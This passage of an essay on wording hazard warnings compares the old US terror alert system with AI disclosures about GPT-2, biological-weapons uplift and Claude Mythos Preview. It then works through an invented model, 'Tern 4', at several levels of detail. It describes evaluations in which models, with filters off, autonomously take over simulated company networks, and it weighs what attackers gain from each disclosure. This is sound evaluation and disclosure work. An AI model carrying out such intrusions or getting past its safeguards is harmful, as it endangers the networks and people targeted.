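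A task force reviewed the system in 2009. The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) records the findings, which co-chair Fran Townsend presented. The task force found that the system had worked reasonably well for emergency services, who had agreed with DHS on what each level required of them, but had done poorly at giving the public useful, credible information. The members split evenly on whether to keep colours or some other graded scale. They agreed that any scale needed substantial reform, and recommended three levels instead of five.

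The task force also wanted alerts to state the type of threat, the credibility of the source and the steps people could take. Security Debrief, which reproduces the report's main points, includes a proposal that alerts lapse after 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping them. The task force also proposed telling the public afterwards what had become of each threat.

DHS announced a replacement for its terror alert system in January 2011 and launched it that April. Janet Napolitano, then head of the department, said the old announcements too often came with "little practical information", according to Neon Tommy's *Homeland Security Introduces New Terror Alert System* (2011). The new system was only for specific or credible threats. Grossman (2015), in a Stanford thesis, noted that it had issued no alerts since its launch. Perhaps no threat qualified in those four years, but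 requiring every warning to be specific can also leave officials with nothing they feel able to publish.

### Three complaints

The task force's requests answer three complaints that people often run together when they call a warning vague.

If readers cannot tell from a label how severe a risk is, the label is always at fault, because a label is meant to convey the kind and amount of harm. The writer can nearly always fix it without giving details of the method, by naming the actor and the outcome and adding a comparison.

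Even a clear label can be false, and readers cannot tell from the label alone. Those who suspect it is false need evidence, or the word of an outsider who has seen the evidence. Most of the GTG-1002 dispute was about this. The label adds to the problem only if it overstates the evidence, for example by using "can" where the writer means "might".

Readers may not be able to tell from a warning what they should do. Schneier's *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System* made this complaint about the colours, comparing them with DEFCON, the US military's alert scale, in which each level triggers set procedures. Sometimes the writer has left the advice out, and sometimes there is none to give because only the developer or a government can act. Even then, the public may want to know how serious the matter is, if only to judge whether those bodies are doing enough.

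If a reader ranks the two warnings correctly but says they believe neither, they are disputing the warnings, not the label. The same distinction between disputing a warning and disputing its label helps with three well-known AI warnings.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text for several paragraphs. It released a much smaller version and held back the full one, citing the risk of misuse, including misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. Many headlines described it simply as an AI too dangerous to release.

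The hazard classes were concrete enough, but readers had no comparison with people, who had been writing fake news and spam for years without help. Readers could not tell whether GPT-2 would make the problem slightly worse or transform it, and this was partly the fault of the label. A measured comparison would have given propagandists nothing to use.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages, ending with the full model in November 2019. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Cornell University researchers working with the company had also asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The full model scored about 6.9 out of 10, and the next largest, which was already public, scored about 6.7. The final release therefore probably added little risk.

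OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 identified the right kinds of misuse but came early. When OpenAI first reported on influence operations that used its models, in May 2024, none had spread far, even though the operators had much stronger models than GPT-2.

Other researchers objected that they could not check whether the claims were true while OpenAI withheld the model. OpenAI answered this objection by releasing the model in stages.

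### Dario Amodei's 2023 testimony

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned a US Senate subcommittee that AI could help people make biological weapons. He said some steps in making them required knowledge that people could not find through Google or in textbooks, and that AI tools could already supply some of it, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a substantial risk that AI would fill in all the missing pieces and let many more people carry out large-scale attacks.

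He based this on a six-month study with biosecurity experts, whose details Anthropic did not publish. His summary still met most of the requirements for a label, because he identified the actors, the outcome and the period, and separated what models could do from what he expected. But "substantial risk" was vague, and one senator might have read it as 10% and another as 60%.

The main difficulty was that outsiders could not tell whether he was right. By the end of 2024, Peppin and colleagues had found four published studies of whether chatbots helped people plan biological attacks. Two were the student exercise without a baseline and RAND's comparison. Another, by OpenAI, involved 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates and found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for its Claude 3 models but not how many people took part. One company, Gryphon Scientific,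 was involved in three of the four studies, so they were less independent than they look.

Those studies tested models from 2023 and early 2024, so they could not test Amodei's forecast for mid-2025 to mid-2026. Their results do fit his description of AI help as incomplete and unreliable. At the start of the forecast period, beginners in the laboratory trial did no better on the main measure with AI than without it. Near the end, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced actors, but these are not the "many more people" Amodei referred to in his testimony.

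There is still no known AI-assisted biological attack, but that does not refute a forecast of substantial risk, because an event with a 20% chance usually doesn't happen. Amodei could have made the forecast easier to check by stating which result would show that AI had filled in the missing pieces, such as a given success rate for beginners in a laboratory. The third question of the reader test covers the same point.

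### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model could find and exploit software flaws. It gave the model to selected organisations for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing. The head of the US Federal Reserve warned the chief executives of the largest banks, and the Governor of the Bank of England said the model might "crack the whole cyber risk world open".

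The Governor's phrase would fail the reader test because it gives no scale. Readers could learn more from AISI's results, which compared the model with its predecessors, although the simulated networks had no active defenders. Anyone who looked beyond the quotations could therefore judge severity fairly easily. In April it was harder to judge whether the model would find as many flaws in real software, but there was a later check on this.

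In the working paper *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared 13 large US firms that had access to the model with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms barred from using it. He counted the publicly recorded flaws in each firm's products from October 2025 to September 2026, covering the six months before the launch and the six months after. He then measured how much more the count grew for the firms with access. If the counts would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups, the difference is the effect of access.

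| Outcome | Result for firms with access |
|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed, against Chinese firms | Up about 120%, or 36 more per firm each month |
| High-impact flaws, against Chinese firms | About two and a half times as many |
| Flaws disclosed, against 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May 2026 | Up about 40%, with weaker statistical support |
| Share exploited within a month, against Chinese firms | Down 0.9 percentage points from 1.4% |
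| Number exploited within three months, against the 26 firms | No detectable change |

The model evidently helped firms find many serious flaws, as Anthropic had warned, though how many is less certain. The 40% figure comes from firms that resemble the 13 more closely, but it covers only the first two months because some of the 26 may have obtained the model in June.

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell mainly because the firms disclosed many more flaws, while attackers exploited about as many as before. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established". In his abstract, he concludes more boldly that AI helped defenders fix flaws "before attackers exploited them", but in the body of the paper he says that the evidence does not yet show this.

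The design has other limits. Anthropic chose the 13 firms, and Chinese firms disclose under different rules. Public records do not show how many flaws remain or whether users installed the fixes. Most importantly, attackers did not have the model, so the study cannot test the frightening half of the warning, about what attackers would do with it.

The third complaint was probably the most pressing for an ordinary company, which could not obtain the model and could not act on a phrase like "crack the whole cyber risk world open." One plain sentence would have helped: "Expect many more security updates than usual in the coming months, and install them quickly." By June, disclosures from the firms with access had risen to more than four times their 2025 average.

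Anthropic said in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them not yet public. That claim is still mostly unchecked. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, which may mean that repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them. Anthropic could follow the terrorism task force's advice to report back by publishing how many of the 10,000 its partners have since confirmed and fixed.

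## One finding written at five levels of detail

The company, models and figures in this case are invented. A developer plans to sell access to a new model, Tern 4, which will run on the developer's servers behind filters that block requests for help with attacks. Before the release, testers switch the filters off and let the model attack a simulated company network 20 times. Nobody defends the network, and the model starts from one computer inside it. Tern 4 takes over the whole network in 4 runs. Its predecessor, Tern 3, failed in all 20 of its runs. Skilled people need about 15 hours for the task.

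The set-up resembles that of AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, in which the model that succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts also faced no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

### Class name

"People could misuse Tern 4 for autonomous computer intrusion."

| What an attacker gains | What a reader can now judge |
|---|---|
| One more product to try | Which kind of harm is at issue |

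The developer could have published the same sentence whether Tern 4 had succeeded in 1 run or in all 20, so readers can't tell how serious the finding is. Attackers gain little from it because autonomous intrusion is already a familiar hazard.

### Scope

"Someone who got past our safeguards could use Tern 4 to take over a small, poorly defended company network without directing each step. Tern 4 did this in a simulation where it started inside the network and nobody was watching for intruders. We have not tested it against real companies."

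| What an attacker gains | What a reader can now judge |
|---|---|
| That the model needs a way in and a weak target | Who is at risk, what could happen to them and how good the evidence is |

Adding the scope improves the warning more than any later addition. Small companies learn the warning concerns them, and large ones with a security team learn the test was easier than an attack on them would be. Attackers already prefer weak targets. AISI similarly described Mythos Preview as able to attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had gained access to the network.

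The sentence naming the class is now redundant. A sentence of advice would be more useful, and AISI included advice such as installing security updates regularly and keeping thorough logs.

### Severity grade

"We rate this hazard 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. A model at 2 sometimes takes over a poorly defended network by itself. At 3 it would succeed more often than not, and at 4 it would succeed against well-defended networks."

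| What an attacker gains | What a reader can now judge |
|---|---|
| That the model often fails | How far this hazard is from the worst the developer can imagine |

The grade adds less than the scope did. Most of its value comes from the definitions, because "2 out of 4" alone might suggest that Tern 4 is half as dangerous as a model can be. The grade helps most when readers compare several warnings from the same company, so a developer that publishes only one could leave it out.

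### Measured result

"Tern 4 took over the simulated network in 4 of 20 attempts. Tern 3, our previous model, failed all 20. Skilled people need about 15 hours for the same task. Because we made only 20 attempts, Tern 4's true success rate could be as low as 1 in 12 or as high as 2 in 5."

| What an attacker gains | What a reader can now judge |
|---|---|
| A rough idea of how many attempts to allow for | How often the model succeeds, and how it compares with the previous one |

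The range in the last sentence is a 95% Wilson interval, a margin of error suited to small numbers of runs. For *k* successes in *n* runs, the calculation uses the constant 1.96:

- The middle of the interval is (*k* + 1.96²/2) / (*n* + 1.96²). For 4 successes in 20 runs this is 5.92 / 23.84, or 24.8%.
- The distance to either end is 1.96 / (*n* + 1.96²) × √(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + 1.96²/4), which here is 16.8 percentage points.

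The interval for Tern 4 therefore runs from about 8% to 42%, and the same calculation for Tern 3 gives 0% to 16%. A simpler textbook formula would give 0% to 0% for Tern 3, which would wrongly imply that 20 failures rule out any chance of success.

The upper end of Tern 4's interval is below 50%, which supports a grade of 2 over a grade of 3. But the interval accounts only for chance variation. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept improving as testers gave it more computing power, up to the limit they set, and expected further gains beyond that. An attacker with a larger budget than the testers might therefore do better than 42%.

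The two intervals overlap, so the comparison with Tern 3 is less certain than "4 against 0" suggests. If the models were equally good and the four successes had fallen at random among the 40 runs, all four would have gone to Tern 4 about once in 19 times. Reporting the average number of steps completed would help. On AISI's network, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32 steps and the next best model averaged 16, so readers could see a difference even though Mythos Preview finished only three times.

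The 15 hours are a measure of how long the task is, not how often skilled people complete it, so readers can't compare them with the 20%. A writer should also say whether anyone timed the work. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which uses a different set of tasks, explains that the institute timed experts on just over a third of them and estimated the rest.

Readers also need to know what other companies' models can do, because someone who saw only the two Tern results might think a new danger had appeared. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step network in 3 of 10 attempts, as Mythos Preview had. If the network in the Tern 4 test is about as hard, an attacker would have little reason to choose Tern 4. The developer could add, "Some models from other companies already do at least as well on similar tests."

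### Method

At this level, the developer would have to publish the facts it is withholding:

- the order in which Tern 4 carried out the intrusion
- the weaknesses in the simulated network
- the software tools the model had
- the instructions the testers gave it
- the point at which most of the 16 failed runs stopped
- the transcripts of all 20 runs
- how the filters work and what gets past them

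| What an attacker gains | What a reader can now judge |
|---|---|
| A working method, and the places where a skilled person should take over | Almost nothing more about severity |

Beyond this level, more detail is no longer worth publishing. A specialist could use the transcripts to check whether the four successes were genuine, but a government institute can do that privately and publish its conclusion. The developer should therefore publish only the scope, the grade and the measured result.

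The company can still publish the list itself, with a reason for withholding each item. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires something similar of companies that train the largest AI models. They may black out parts of the safety documents the law makes them publish, for reasons that include public safety and trade secrets, but they must describe the "character and justification" of what they removed and keep the full text for five years. A reader of the Tern 4 warning could then at least see whether the company's stated reason was to protect the public or its business.

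### If the public did not know about the hazard

If the 4 successful runs had revealed a kind of harm that nobody outside the company had thought of, the class name would be the most dangerous fact in the warning. The developer might leave it out but still give the grade and the counts, writing, "Tern 4 can cause a serious kind of harm that we are not naming yet. It did so in 4 of 20 tests, and we rate it 2 out of 4."

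| What an attacker gains | What a reader can now judge |
|---|---|
| That there is something new to find, and which model to find it with | That the developer is worried, but not who is at risk or what to do |

This is a bad trade-off, because attackers would learn where to look but readers would learn nothing they could act on. The Frontier Model Forum normally favours publishing the main findings of biology tests, except when they confirm a specific new threat. The developer should first tell the people who could build a defence, and publish nothing until they have had time to build it. Silence does the public little harm before the release, since no outsider can use the model. If the company releases Tern 4 anyway, customers and possible victims are exposed to a hazard they have never heard of, and silence becomes much harder to justify.

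The California law might not force the company to disclose the hazard. It requires the largest developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they release a model, but they have to describe a redaction only as far as the reason for it allows, so a company could remove the hazard's name and explain very little. The law also defines catastrophic risk through a short list of dangers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks without human oversight, and a new hazard might not be on it.

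### If anyone could download the model

Suppose the hazard is familiar again, but people have already downloaded Tern 4. Anyone running the model on their own computers can leave out the filters, so the first sentence of the scope would have to change to "Anyone with suitable computers could use Tern 4 to take over a small, poorly defended company network." The developer should also say that nobody can recall the model.

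| What an attacker gains | What a reader can now judge |
|---|---|
| The name of a model that will do this, with no company able to cut them off | That the developer can't protect them, so they have to protect themselves |

An attacker gains much more from the same figures than when Tern 4 ran on the company's servers. It still seems right to publish the name and the result, because companies that run their own networks are now the only ones who can reduce the harm. The developer can give them a head start by sending the result to a national cybersecurity agency a few weeks before publishing. If the developer had discovered this before releasing the model, it could have kept Tern 4 on its own servers, which would have been better.

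The warning would also need a forecast, because other people will keep improving a model they can download. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers of such models to predict performance 12 to 24 months ahead, compared with 3 to 6 months for other models. A model can improve quickly even without a new release. AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which completed the 32-step network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. That difference could be luck, but the later version also completed a second network in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done. The developer of Tern 4 should therefore date its grade of 2 and say whether it expects other people to raise the model to 3.

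### If there were only three runs

With 3 runs for each model, the developer might have seen one success for Tern 4 and none for Tern 3. The intervals would then run from 6% to 79% for Tern 4 and from 0% to 56% for Tern 3. If the models were equally good, the single success would have come from Tern 4 half the time, so the comparison has to be dropped.

The developer can keep the scope, because one genuine success is enough to show that the model can do it. It would have to change the grade to "2 or 3", since the interval extends well above and well below 50%. It should report the result as "1 of 3 attempts", not "33%".

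| What an attacker gains | What a reader can now judge |
|---|---|
| That success is possible, but not how many attempts to allow for | That the model can do it, but not how often or whether it is new |

A model that succeeds 20% of the time would also fail three times in a row about half the time. The developer could then have reported that Tern 4 "did not complete the intrusion", and readers would have taken a lucky result as reassurance. After three failures, it could honestly say only that the ability "cannot be ruled out". NIST warns that when evaluators don't quantify uncertainty accurately, it can be difficult or impossible to base decisions on their results. Running the test 17 more times would improve the warning more than any rewording, and if there isn't time before launch, the developer should say so.

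### Checklist

The writer of the Tern 4 warning would skip the row on misuse, because nobody outside the company has used the model yet.

| Step | Before publishing |
|---|---|
| Sort the facts | List each fact separately and mark it public, restricted or private. Reread the public facts together. Arrange who will receive the others. List the kinds of fact withheld, with reasons. |
| Estimate what the name reveals | Ask whether the hazard class would surprise experts. Count the possibilities left once an attacker combines the name with repairs, product names and earlier statements. |
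| Word the label | State the actor, the broad route, the AI ability and the outcome. Give a dated comparison. Choose "shown", "suspected" or "cannot be ruled out". |
| Add a grade | Define the grade and the top of the scale. Print the attributes beside the number. Name the company and the version of its policy. |
| Report test results | Give successes and attempts as counts. Add a baseline, the model version, whether safeguards were on and what made the test easier than reality. |
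| Report real misuse | Separate what the company saw from what it inferred. Define the unit behind every percentage. Separate targets from confirmed break-ins. State what a ban or refusal did not stop. |
| Check the readers | Show about 20 outsiders the draft beside a warning about a graver or milder finding. Rewrite it if fewer than 15 pick the graver one. Add what readers can do, and a date for reporting back. |
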